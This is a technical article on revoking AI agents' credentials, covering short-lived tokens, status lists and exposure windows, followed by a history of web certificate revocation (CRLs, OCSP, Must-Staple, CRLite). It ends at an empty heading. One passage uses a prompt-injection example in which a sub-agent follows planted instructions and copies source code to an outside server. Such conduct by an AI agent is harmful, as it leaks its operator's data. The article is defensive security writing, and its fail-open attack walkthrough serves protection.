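# Revoking the credentials of AI agents: status lists, short lifetimes and how they fail

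## What it means to revoke an agent's credential

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files, querying databases or making payments. The agent proves its identity or permissions to a service by presenting a credential, which is signed data (a certificate, an access token or an attestation). The issuer signs the credential, and the verifier receives it and decides whether to accept it. Most credentials have a stated lifetime and expire when it ends, which the verifier checks against its own clock. Revoking a credential means making it invalid before then.

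Organisations have revoked website certificates and employee logins for decades. Revoking an agent's credential has to work on software that makes many calls a minute, may exist for only a few minutes, and hands parts of its authority to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, called revocation in such systems a critical and "largely unsolved" problem.

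### One credential, from issue to verification

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated library throughout a large code base, and the agent splits the job among 50 sub-agents, one per directory. The company's authorization server, which is the issuer in this example, signs a token for the coding agent and then a narrower one for each sub-agent, valid for one hour and only for that sub-agent's directory, for a total of 51 credentials. The sequence of grants from the developer to the agent and on to its sub-agents is called a delegation chain.

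*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a common format for such tokens, a short set of named fields with a signature. The fields include the issuer, the subject (here, sub-agent 17), the audience (the service the token is for), the time of issue, the expiry time and an identifier unique to that token. All six are optional in the standard, so a well-formed token can have no expiry time.

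To commit a file, sub-agent 17 sends its token to a tool gateway, a server between agents and the tools they call. As the verifier, the gateway checks credentials and may cache the result. It makes these checks without contacting the issuer. It checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it already has, then compares the audience with its own name and the expiry time with its clock. If the permissions also cover the commit, it passes the call to the tool.

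Now the issuer decides that sub-agent 17 should lose its access. The gateway checks the token using only the public key and the time of day. The issuer's decision changes none of these, so the gateway keeps accepting the token until it expires.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, trace this to a design choice in OAuth 2.0, the standard by which a program obtains limited access to a service on someone's behalf. A self-contained token holds everything the verifier needs. A handle is only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps, so the verifier has to check with the issuer each time the handle is presented, and a revocation takes effect at the next check. These checks add traffic. If the 50 sub-agents each made one call a second, the issuer would have to answer 180,000 checks an hour for a single job. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens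 for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats the extra delay as acceptable in most cases.

OAuth has a standard revocation request, which the program holding a token sends to the issuer to give the token up. Servers must support this request for refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that a program trades for new access tokens, but Lodderstedt and colleagues only recommend supporting it for access tokens. On a server without that support, revoking the refresh token leaves every access token already issued working until it expires. A dashboard button marked "revoke access" may therefore only stop the program from getting new access tokens.

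### Five acts that pass for revocation

"We revoked the agent" can describe any of these:

| Act | What changes | What may go on working |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | The issuer makes it invalid for good | The agent's process, and its other credentials |
| Suspending a credential | The issuer makes it invalid for a time | The same, and the credential itself once the issuer lifts the suspension |
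| Letting it expire | The stated end passes on the verifier's clock | Renewal |
| Replacing the key | The agent gets a new key and a credential to match | The old key with the old credential |
| Stopping the process | The operator halts the running agent | Every credential it held |

A verifier rejects a call whether the agent's credential is suspended or revoked, but a suspension can be lifted. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives the two states separate codes in a status list, which is a signed, compressed array of bits with one position for each credential. It also has the verifier check expiry before status, so an expired token counts as expired even if the list still marks it as valid.

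Expiry is appealing mostly because it needs no action from anybody, but it ends only one token, not the agent's access. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, assign the same error code to expired, revoked and malformed tokens, and a program that receives it may request a new token and try again. An agent whose token has been revoked will therefore probably request a replacement, as it already does every hour, and the revocation holds only if the issuer refuses.

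Stopping an agent's process is the weakest way to withdraw its authority, though it is what people try first. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents that separates an agent's identity from its running instance, so that the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority. Killing the instance under that design leaves the authority in place. The 50 sub-agents may also keep running after the coding agent that started them has stopped.

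The opposite mistake is to revoke a credential and assume that the work has stopped cleanly. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) defines a process state called "draining", in which an agent finishes its current work and accepts nothing new. The agent needs its credentials to finish, and if the issuer revokes them halfway through, some directories will have the new library and others the old one. The AOS design therefore requires a revocation to define what happens to operations already under way.

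South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. An agent with no valid credential may still have a registration and trusted relationships with other services, and those can be enough to obtain a new credential.

### Who holds the key

Four situations call for revocation. Which act helps depends on who has the key when the decision comes.

When a thief steals an agent's key, the verifier cannot tell the thief from the agent, so revoking the credential locks out both. The agent then needs a new key and a new credential immediately. Replacement and revocation belong together, because replacement alone leaves the thief with a working credential. If the credential is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it without proof that they own a key, the thief needs only a copy of the token, perhaps from a log file. How much work stops depends on how the operator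 handed out the credentials. If the 50 sub-agents had shared one, revoking it after a single theft would stop all 50.

An agent can also misbehave with its key intact. Sub-agent 17 reads a file containing planted instructions (a prompt injection) and begins copying source code to an outside server. Replacing the key does not help, because the same agent receives the new one. Nor does requiring proof that the caller owns the key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proof does not show whether the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose. The operator cannot count on the agent to hand in its own token, so the issuer has to invalidate the token and refuse to renew it. Suspension suits this case because the first alarm may well be false.

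Finished tasks and departed owners involve no attacker. If the sub-agents finish in 20 minutes, their one-hour tokens leave 50 live credentials in memory or in discarded containers for another 40. Each is a small risk, but churn, the rate at which agents and their credentials come and go, makes them numerous. Setting a token's lifetime close to the length of the task removes most of this risk. It doesn't help when an agent's owner has left the company, because the agent is still running and renewing its credentials. Somebody has to transfer it or shut it down. The OAuth revocation request fits this third case best, because Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it to clean up abandoned tokens and state that it is not in general a countermeasure against theft.

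The worst case is a compromised issuer. An attacker with the issuer's signing key can make credentials for agents that never existed, with any expiry date, so short lifetimes offer no protection. A status list may fail too, because the rules in Looker and colleagues allow an issuer to sign its lists with the same key as its tokens. The issuer then has to rely on every verifier to stop trusting that key, which also invalidates all the legitimate credentials signed with it, including the 51 in the example.

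### Lifecycle states and triggers

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A registered agent has a record of its owner, operator and permitted tools. An active agent is working, and a suspended agent has temporarily lost its authority. Retirement is permanent, but the record is kept so that investigators can still attribute past actions to the agent. The main argument for the scheme is that it separates revocation from deletion.

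Other proposals use different states. *TessIndex* (2026) has statuses including pending, active, verified, expired, suspended and revoked. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) has draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired, which determine whether other agents can find the agent in a registry. Hiding an agent from a directory does not invalidate a token it already has. In any of these schemes, the state affects credentials only if the issuer checks it before signing and passes changes on to verifiers. The four-state model comes from a review of 89 sources and has not been tested in a trial. Its proposers acknowledge that other designs may suit other settings.

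The triggers for revoking an agent's credential are more distinctive. Human employees usually lose access because they have left or changed jobs. For agents, Surapani and colleagues list the end of a task, the cancellation of a workflow, a leaked credential and abnormal patterns of calls. They also list several triggers with no close human counterpart: a change of prompt or model, poisoned memory (false or hostile content in what the agent stores between steps), and the removal of a tool. They also warn of tool-set drift, in which an agent becomes able to do more although nobody has deployed new code. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, or the operator of a tool may rewrite its description.

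These triggers all matter because the issuer granted the credential to an agent that behaved in a certain way, and that behaviour depends on the model, prompt, memory and tools. The signature still verifies after any of them changes. Revoking the credential after every edit would be excessive if each replacement needed slow manual approval, since ten prompt edits a day would mean 510 new credentials for the coding job alone. It would take much less work if the issuer automatically checked the agent's configuration whenever it renewed a short-lived token. South describes identity tokens that include the agent's model, provider and version, which would expose a change of model at renewal. Poisoned memory is harder to detect because no version number changes.

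### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the decision to revoke until the last verifier stops accepting the credential. Its maximum length depends on how verifiers learn that a credential is no longer valid.

When expiry is the only mechanism, the window is at most the remaining lifetime plus clock error. Clock error includes both a verifier's slow clock and the grace period that many verifiers allow on purpose, which Jones and colleagues say is usually no more than a few minutes. A three-minute error adds 5 per cent to the lifetime of a one-hour token but 60 per cent to that of a five-minute token. The bound holds only if the issuer refuses renewal from the moment of the decision to revoke.

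In the worst case with a published list, the issuer decides to revoke a credential just after publishing, so the revocation waits a full publication interval for the next list. A verifier that fetched the old list just before the new one appeared then keeps it for its whole cache time, the time to live (TTL). The window is therefore at most the publication interval plus the TTL plus clock error. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the TTL from when the verifier fetches the list, which spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, they also describe counting it from when the list was issued, which removes nearly all of the TTL from the window if the TTL equals the publication interval.

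A verifier that checks both will reject the credential as soon as either check fails, which gives

exposure window ≤ min(remaining lifetime, publication interval + cache time) + clock error

provided that verifiers fail closed. To fail closed is to reject a credential whose status the verifier cannot check; to fail open is to accept it. (The literature on web certificates uses "hard-fail" and "soft-fail".) If verifiers fail open, an attacker who can block their access to the list gets the full remaining lifetime back. If they fail closed, an outage at the list server eventually stops all 50 sub-agents, none of which did anything wrong. Looker and colleagues come down on the side of rejection, though as a recommendation and not a requirement. A gateway that caches its own verdicts adds that cache time too, unless it rechecks expiry and status on every call.

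The exposure window excludes the time before anyone decides to revoke, so total exposure is detection time plus that window. Suppose sub-agent 17 receives a one-hour token at 10:00, a thief copies it at 10:05, and the operator notices and revokes it at 10:25. Detection has taken 20 minutes, and the token has 35 minutes left. The issuer publishes a list every 10 minutes, verifiers cache it for 5 minutes, and clock error is 2 minutes.

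| Arrangement | Exposure window (minutes) | Total exposure (minutes) | Thief locked out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 35 + 2 = 37 | 57 | 11:02 |
| List alone | 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 | 37 | 10:42 |
| Both, failing closed | min(35, 15) + 2 = 17 | 37 | 10:42 |
| Both, failing open, list blocked | 35 + 2 = 37 | 57 | 11:02 |

With a 15-minute token, the stolen copy would have expired by 10:17, eight minutes before anyone noticed the theft. If the thief had also taken the means of renewal, though, the last token obtained before 10:25 could have run until 10:42, the same as with the list. In both of these cases, the 20 minutes it took to detect the theft are more than half of the total.

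Minutes may be the wrong unit for limiting an agent's credential. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) multiplies an agent's speed by its credential's lifetime to get an upper limit on the harm, counted in operations. At one call a second, the 17-minute window allows 1,020 calls, or 51,000 if the attacker controls all 50 sub-agents. Instead, the paper proposes a credential that is valid for a fixed number of operations, so a faster agent only uses it up sooner. South favours the same kind of limit, arguing that time-based expiry suits fast agents badly. With a limit of 100 operations each, the 50 sub-agents could make at most 5,000 calls after the revocation. But if several verifiers accept the same credential, they need a shared count, which brings back some of the traffic that self-contained tokens avoid.

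## Revocation lists and online status checks on the Web

The Web has long used both published lists and checks with the issuer to tell verifiers about revocations. The credential is a certificate, which ties a website's domain name to a public key and which the site presents whenever a browser opens an encrypted connection. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), and the verifier is the browser. Browsers trust a small set of root certificates that come with the browser or the operating system, so a site usually sends a chain made up of its own certificate (the leaf) and one or more intermediate certificates that link it to a root. A careful browser would check the status of every certificate in the chain below the root.

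### The certificate revocation list

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a file that a CA signs and publishes. Each certificate carries the web address of the list that covers it, and the browser downloads that list and looks for the certificate's serial number.

| Field | What it holds | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The name of the CA behind the list | Matches it to the certificate's issuer |
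| thisUpdate | The time of issue | Rejects a list dated in the future |
| nextUpdate | The time by which the CA will issue the next list | Fetches a new list once this time has passed |
| Serial number (one per entry) | The number of a revoked certificate, unique within that CA | Looks for the number of the certificate in hand |
| Revocation date (one per entry) | When the CA revoked it | Mostly useful for judging older signatures, such as those on software |
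| Reason code (optional, per entry) | Why the CA revoked it | Usually nothing |
| Signature | The CA's signature over the whole list | Checks it with the CA's public key |

The CA has to publish a new list before nextUpdate even if it has revoked nothing. Without that deadline, an attacker could keep giving a verifier a list from before the revocation, and its signature would still be valid. The deadline also limits how long a verifier may reuse its copy, so it works like the cache time in the exposure window. If a browser fetches a list on Sunday with a nextUpdate seven days later, and the CA revokes a certificate on Monday, the browser can keep accepting that certificate until the following Sunday.

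The reason codes include key compromise, replacement by a newer certificate, withdrawal of a privilege and "certificate hold", which is a suspension. They could let a verifier treat a stolen key more urgently than a retired server, but CAs rarely fill them in. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (PKI is public key infrastructure, the system of CAs and certificates) that the vast majority of revocations had no reason code.

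A CA may drop an entry once the certificate has expired, so the length of a list depends on how many certificates the CA revokes a day and how long they had left. If a CA revokes 1,000 certificates a day with an average of 180 days left, the list levels off at 180,000 entries, or 6.8 MB at the average of 38 bytes an entry that Liu and colleagues measured. If the certificates last only seven days and revocations at the same rate are spread evenly over their lifetimes, the average time left is three and a half days and the list shrinks to 133 KB.

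To deal with long lists, the standard provides delta lists. A delta list holds only the changes since an earlier full list, which it identifies by number. In the first example, a daily delta would contain about 38 KB of new entries. But the verifier must already have the matching full list, so a browser checking a certificate from this CA for the first time still has to download all 6.8 MB.

### The Online Certificate Status Protocol

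With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks about one certificate instead of downloading a list. It gets the address of the CA's server, called a responder, from the certificate. Its request contains the certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and key, so the responder can identify which issuer the number belongs to.

In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018) describe the signed response that an OCSP responder returns. It repeats the certificate's serial number and gives the time the responder produced the response, the thisUpdate and nextUpdate times, and one of three statuses. "Good" means only that the CA has not revoked the certificate, so the browser still has to check expiry. "Revoked" can also mean that the CA never issued the certificate. A CRL cannot show this, because a CA cannot list the serial number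 of a forgery it doesn't know about. "Unknown" means that the responder has no information, and the browser may then try another source, such as the CRL.

OCSP responses are small, typically under 1 KB. A browser may cache one until its nextUpdate time, so it is not necessarily fresher than a list. Chung and colleagues found a median validity period of about a week, which allows the same seven-day window as the Sunday list. They also found 11 responders that issued answers valid for more than a month, the longest for 1,251 days.

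With stapling, the website's server, instead of the browser, requests the OCSP response for the site's certificate. The server caches the response and sends it with the certificate when a browser connects. The browser doesn't have to contact the CA, so it loses no time and reveals nothing to the CA. The site cannot forge a good status, because the CA signs the response. But ordinary stapling covers only the leaf certificate, and it is optional, so a browser that receives no staple cannot tell whether the site never set up stapling or an attacker left the staple out.

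The Must-Staple extension, which the CA writes into a certificate at issuance, instructs browsers to refuse the connection unless the server staples a valid response. Browsers then fail closed, but only for sites that asked for the extension. A thief with the private key can still save the last "good" response from before the revocation and staple it until it expires, so Must-Staple only shortens the exposure window to the validity period of a response.

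### What checking cost

Liu and colleagues measured how site owners, CAs and browsers handle revocation. They used 74 roughly weekly scans by the security company Rapid7, which covered the standard port for secure websites across the whole IPv4 address space between October 2013 and March 2015. The scans found 38.5 million distinct certificates. Most were of no use to a browser, such as those that home routers sign for themselves, but 5.07 million leaf certificates passed validation. From October 2014 the team also made daily downloads of all 2,800 CRLs that the certificates pointed to.

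The best-known figure in "An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI" is that CAs had revoked 8 per cent of the certificates served. That figure covers every unexpired certificate that had appeared in the scans, including those that sites had already replaced. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in 2014 that could expose private keys; before that, the share was just over 1 per cent. Among certificates that servers were still presenting, about 0.6 per cent were revoked. Most of those probably belonged to honest sites that had failed to update a machine, such as a remote-access server at Apple. None of these figures measures attacks, because the scans could hardly have found a thief who used a stolen key against a few chosen victims.

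Fetching the lists was a burden for browsers. Half of all CRLs were under 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 KB, and the largest list, one of Apple's with more than 2.6 million entries, was 76 MB. GoDaddy had split its revocations among 322 lists, but the list for its average certificate was still over 1 MB. Caching helped little, since 95 per cent of the lists expired in less than a day.

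OCSP used much less data but made the browser wait. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, put the median successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Chung and colleagues cite a much lower median of 20 milliseconds, measured in 2016 after CAs had put most of their responders behind content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of answers on servers around the world.

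The privacy problem did not go away. Every request gives the CA a visitor's network address and the site that the visitor is opening.

Responders were also unreliable. Chung and colleagues sent 14,634 requests to 536 responders every hour from six cities or regions, from April to September 2018. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2 per cent in Virginia to 5.7 per cent in São Paulo. They also give an overall average of 1.7 per cent, which is inconsistent with the regional figures. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage, usually of a few hours. In the worst case, the CA Comodo's responders were unreachable from three of the six locations for two hours, which affected about 163,000 of the million most popular domains. For most of the study, no client in São Paulo could have used OCSP to check whether the bank Wells Fargo's certificate had been revoked.

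A few OCSP responders returned only the character "0" for hours. Others dated their answers slightly in the future, so a browser with an accurate clock would reject them. Of 1,193 CRLs compared with OCSP responses from the same CAs, seven conflicted with those responses on at least one certificate. Two of the CAs explained that they kept separate databases for the two services. An issuer of agents' tokens that offered both a status list and an online check would also risk giving conflicting answers unless both used the same records.

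### How an attacker defeats a fail-open check

Given all these failures, browsers mostly failed open. The weakness of this policy shows up when someone attacks it:

1. A thief copies the private key of a bank's website. The bank notices and its CA revokes the certificate.
2. The thief sets up a fake Wi-Fi access point in a café. Some position of this kind is necessary, because otherwise a customer's traffic goes to the real bank.
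3. A customer opens the bank's site. The access point sends the connection to the thief's server, which presents the revoked certificate and proves that it has the key.
4. The browser asks the CA for the certificate's status. The request travels through the same access point, which drops it.
5. The browser receives no answer, assumes a network fault and accepts the certificate.

The thief can also answer the request with a forged "try later" error, since OCSP error messages carry no signature. Langley tested the simpler attack for ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), using a small proxy that let encrypted connections through and returned an error for every other request, including all status checks. Internet Explorer 8 showed no warning. Firefox 3.6 dropped the mark it normally showed for sites with more thoroughly vetted certificates, but Langley missed this until a reader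 pointed it out. Chrome 12 displayed a warning that it also used for a much more common and less serious fault. A year later he wrote that such checks fail when they are needed.

An attacker who is close to the website, or who has hijacked its domain name, receives the site's traffic but cannot block a distant visitor's request to the CA. In 2011 Langley thought that revocation would work against this attacker, but ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. The attacker can staple an old "good" response that is still valid for some days. The attacker can also obtain new certificates, because CAs issue them to whoever can show control of a domain, and can move from one CA to the next as the owner gets each certificate revoked.

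Langley's argument against fail-open checks depends on the attacker being able to block the check, which limits how far it applies to agents. Langley himself exempted signed software, because someone who emails a victim a malicious program with a stolen signature does not control the victim's network, so even a fail-open check makes the attack considerably harder. A thief who finds an agent's bearer token in a log file is in much the same position, presenting the token to a tool gateway from outside and usually unable to interfere with the gateway's connection to the issuer. A fail-open check would stop this thief most of the time, but it would not stop one who can overload the status server. An attacker who controls 50 sub-agents might manage that with their ordinary traffic.

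### Why browsers would not fail closed

Failing closed would defeat the café attack, since the thief could still block the customer's connection but could not impersonate the bank. Firefox had a setting for it in 2011, but users had to find it and turn it on themselves. Langley gave several reasons why no browser maker would turn it on for everyone. Hotels and airports often make people log in on an encrypted page while blocking all other traffic, including requests to the CA, so a browser that failed closed could not open the login page. An outage at one large CA would make a large part of the Web unreachable. Attackers could cause such an outage by flooding the CA's servers, and the CAs might be unable to afford the defence.

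Browser makers also had a commercial reason to fail open, since a strict browser looks broken to users if a less strict one opens the same page. Liu and colleagues point this out but still favour failing closed. They argue that CDNs can protect responders as they protect other websites, and that angry customers would push CAs to improve unreliable responders. The outages that Chung and colleagues recorded three years later suggest that some responders were still unreliable. If browsers had failed closed during Comodo's two-hour outage, any visitor without a cached or stapled answer would have lost access to those 163,000 domains.

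These reasons are weaker for a tool gateway. A gateway does not sit behind a hotel login page, and it deals with a handful of issuers, while a browser deals with hundreds. It can also keep a recent copy of each issuer's status data to use during a short outage. The dependence on a single issuer remains, and the operator must decide how long to let agents keep working on old data.

In 2015, some browsers did even less than a fail-open policy requires. Liu and colleagues ran 244 test cases on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, varying the chain length, the position of the revoked certificate and the type of server failure. Internet Explorer checked the most, and version 11 rejected a leaf certificate if it could not find the certificate's status. Firefox never checked CRLs, and for ordinary certificates it sent an OCSP request only for the leaf. Chrome on a Mac made no online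 check for ordinary certificates and relied on a short list of revocations that Google sent to the browser in advance.

None of the tested mobile browsers checked whether certificates had been revoked. The two Android browsers asked sites for a stapled response but connected even when it marked the certificate as revoked. Saving battery and data could explain why browsers didn't query CAs, but not why the Android browsers ignored responses they had already received.

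### Must-Staple in practice

By 2018 the Must-Staple extension was nearly three years old and addressed most of the complaints about OCSP. But Chung and colleagues found it in just 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates, or about 0.03 per cent, and in only 100 certificates from the million most popular sites.

Researchers obtained a Must-Staple certificate for a test site, configured the server not to send the staple, and visited the site with the main browsers. Every browser asked for a staple, but only Firefox, on desktop computers and Android, refused to connect without one. The others loaded the page without sending their own status request to the CA.

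Neither Apache nor Nginx, two of the most widely used web servers, fetched an OCSP response before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait, while Nginx sent no staple, so Firefox would have rejected the connection. Apache also handled errors worse than Nginx. If the responder failed, Apache discarded a stored response that was still valid, and it kept sending responses after they had expired. A site owner who adopted Must-Staple therefore risked losing visitors when someone else's responder failed, and protected only visitors who used Firefox.

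A Chromium developer, replying in the discussion thread *Feature request*, wrote that the extension was not on the browser's roadmap. He did not consider the idea fundamentally flawed, but said that Google's measurements showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". One user asked whether those measurements were public. Because most browsers ignored the extension, site owners had little reason to adopt it, and with so few certificates using it, browser makers had little reason to enforce it.

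### OCSP becomes optional

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted CAs. Its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory. The CAs voted for it by 28 to 1, and Google, Mozilla and Apple supported it. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* notes that the rules bind a CA only once the makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them. In practice, they enforce the rules through their power to remove a CA from the trusted set.

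Under the ballot, which took effect in March 2024, a CA must publish a new CRL within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even with no new revocations, it must publish one at least every seven days if all its certificates contain an OCSP address, and every four days otherwise. A CA may split its CRL into parts if together they make up the full list. CAs that still run OCSP must follow the older rules for it. To prevent gaps in coverage, for example, a CA whose responses are valid for 16 hours or more must have a new one ready at least eight hours before the old one expires.

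Even with these deadlines, a browser can accept a revoked certificate for days. A CRL may stay valid for ten days, so a browser that downloads one issued just before the CA records a revocation can rely on it for nearly that long, even though the CA must publish a corrected list within 24 hours. The ballot exempts certificates with very short lifetimes from revocation altogether. The limit was ten days at first and is seven days for certificates issued since 15 March 2026. A stolen seven-day certificate that nobody revokes can therefore stop working sooner than a revoked long-lived one.

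OCSP's role in the rules is still shrinking. An August draft of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) would only recommend including the part of the certificate that holds the OCSP address. The change had passed its first vote by early September but had not yet taken effect.

### Let's Encrypt turns its service off

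Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues more certificates than any other, explained how it would withdraw from OCSP in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. From 30 January 2025 it refused Must-Staple requests from accounts that had not used the extension before. On 7 May it stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates and refused all Must-Staple requests, and on 6 August it switched off the responders. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so the last ones with an OCSP address had expired the day before. If they had been valid for years, it would have had to keep the responders running for years. Its exit also left Must-Staple with almost no users, since it had issued 97 per cent of the Must-Staple certificates that Chung and colleagues counted.

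Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service mainly to protect privacy. Writing for Let's Encrypt, Aas (2025) explained in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that it deliberately kept no record of who asked about which site, but that it could retain such data by accident or a government could compel it to collect them. A CRL avoids this problem because every browser downloads the same file. The second reason was the work of running the service, which at its peak in early 2025 handled about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second, of which 15,000 a second got past the CDN to Let's Encrypt's own servers. Scott Helme, who writes about web security, welcomed the decision, arguing that a check that browsers skip when it fails adds no security.

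A busy population of agents could generate that load. Without caching, the coding job's 180,000 checks an hour come to 50 a second, so 2,800 such jobs at once would match Let's Encrypt's peak. A CDN would also help these jobs less. Let's Encrypt's CDN could answer about nine in ten requests because many browsers check the same website's certificate, whereas perhaps only one or two gateways ever check a given sub-agent's token. Any caching would have to happen in the gateway, where it lengthens the exposure window.

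Some users objected, including a site operator posting as "patch-work" in *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a thread on the CA's forum. He complained that his scheduled renewals had begun to fail because they still requested Must-Staple, and that he had to undo a correct stapling setup because others had got theirs wrong. He rejected the privacy argument on the grounds that Let's Encrypt kept no data, and he worried about how much list data browsers would have to download, which he estimated at 8 GB in the worst case for Let's Encrypt alone. Other users replied that few operators had ever got stapling right, that Chrome and Edge did not properly check OCSP anyway, and that Mozilla's CRLite compresses the data to a tiny fraction of that size.

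They had less to say about his other complaint, that it was madness to expect mail servers and the many other programs that use the same certificates to manage revocation lists. Let's Encrypt had warned people who used its certificates for virtual private networks to make sure that their software could cope without an OCSP address. A tool gateway is in the same position as those programs. It has no browser maker to collect, compress and deliver the lists, so its operator has to arrange that or do without.

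## Revocation data pushed to the verifier

Browser makers worked around the weaknesses of per-connection checks by delivering revocation data in advance. The maker downloads the CAs' lists, combines them into one compact file and sends it to every copy of the browser, which looks up each certificate on the user's device. The CA learns nothing about the visit, and the lookup adds almost no delay. An attacker can still block the file, but Adam Langley argued on ImperialViolet in 2012 that this is much harder than blocking an online check, because the attacker has to block it constantly from the moment of revocation. The thief with the fake access point controls a customer's connection only while the customer is in the café.

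The main obstacle to pushing revocation data was its size. According to Mozilla's August 2025 progress report *CRLite*, CAs publish about 3,000 active CRLs totaling 300 MB, and a browser would have to download them regularly to stay current. The first systems therefore delivered only a small selection of the data.

### Partial lists: CRLSets and OneCRL

Google's selection of revocations for Chrome, the CRLSet, arrives through the browser's update mechanism and takes effect without a restart. According to *CRLSets*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, it is mainly meant to block certificates quickly in an emergency. It also carries some routine revocations. Google publishes the code that reads the sets but not the process that selects their contents.

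CRLSets have carried only a small share of revocations. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, who proposed a complete alternative in *CRLite* (2017), counted 14,436 entries when CAs had revoked 12.7 million unexpired certificates, a share of about 0.1 per cent. By August 2025 CRLSets held 35,000 of four million revocations, or about 1 per cent.

According to an older Chromium page, Google used to cap the file at 250 KB and leave out revocations with less serious reason codes. If one CA's list suddenly grew enough to break the cap, Google typically dropped that list, so a CA risked losing coverage just when it had to revoke many certificates at once.

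In 2024 Chrome added revocations that CAs had marked as key compromise to its CRLSet, and a Google engineer said that browsers should block these within 24 to 48 hours. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) reports that the CRLSet of 16 October 2024 had 28,669 entries, and that 28,575 certificates had the key compromise reason code on the same day. The similar totals suggest, but do not prove, that key compromise accounts for most of the set.

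Mozilla objects that reason codes do not reliably show which revoked certificates are dangerous. About half of all revocations have no specified reason, and some of those probably involve security problems that the certificate's owner did not want to disclose.

Firefox's revocation list, OneCRL, covered only intermediate certificates when it launched in 2015, to limit its size, as Mozilla's *Revoking Intermediate Certificates* (2015) explains. Until then, Mozilla had to release a new version of Firefox after each serious incident and wait for users to install it. OneCRL had 357 entries in January 2017, about 0.003 per cent of all revocations, but that percentage understates its usefulness. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes it as holding every CA certificate that a CA has revoked, plus a few exceptional cases that staff add by hand, usually after a security incident.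 Mozilla usually updates it monthly.

Neither CRLSets nor OneCRL could have grown to cover every revocation. Larisch and colleagues calculated that 12.7 million revocations would take 166 MB as a CRLSet and 2.9 GB in OneCRL's format.

### The filter cascade

CRLite stores all revocations in less than one byte each. The original design uses Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses one or more hash functions to compute positions in the row from the item, then sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the item is certainly not in the filter. If all are 1, the item is probably there, but other items may have set those bits. A browser that relied on one Bloom filter of revoked certificates would therefore reject some websites whose certificates had not been revoked.

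Listing all of a Bloom filter's false positives requires knowing every item that might be looked up. Browsers look up only certificates, and Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue, provides a nearly complete list of those. A server called the aggregator can test every unrevoked certificate against the filter and put the ones that match by mistake into a second filter. It then puts any revoked certificates that the second filter matches by mistake into a third, and continues until no errors are left.

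Suppose a CA has issued ten certificates, with serial numbers 14, 19, 22, 23, 26, 27, 35, 41, 48 and 52, and has revoked 14 and 35. To keep the arithmetic simple, each level uses a single hash function, the remainder after dividing the serial number by the level's number of bits.

| Level | Bits | Serial numbers entered | Positions set to 1 | Matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14, 35 | 6, 3 | 19, 22, 27 |
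| 2 | 5 | 19, 22, 27 | 4, 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 2 | None |

A lookup goes down the levels until it finds a 0. A 0 at an odd level means the certificate is not revoked, and a 0 at an even level means it is. Because this cascade has an odd number of levels, a certificate that matches at every level is revoked.

- Certificate 41 leaves remainder 1 at level 1. That bit is 0, so the certificate is not revoked.
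- Certificate 27 matches at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 its remainder is 0, where the bit is 0, so it is not revoked.
- Certificate 35 matches at level 1 but not at level 2, so it is revoked.
- Certificate 14 matches at all three levels, so it is revoked.

Now suppose the CA issues certificate 43 after the aggregator has built the cascade. Its remainder is 3 at both levels, which matches at level 1 but not at level 2, so the cascade wrongly gives "revoked". The guarantee covers only the certificates the aggregator knew about. A browser must therefore first check whether a certificate was in the aggregator's collection, by comparing the log timestamps attached to the certificate with the period the filter covers.

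The toy cascade uses 16 bits, more than the ten needed to store one yes-or-no bit per certificate. The method saves space when only a small fraction of many certificates is revoked. For *r* revoked certificates out of *n*, Larisch and colleagues derived an expected size of about 1.44 *r* log₂(*n*/*r*) + 4.2 *r* bits. For 12.7 million revoked out of 30 million, this gives 9.5 MB, close to the 10 MB their prototype produced.

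### Clubcards

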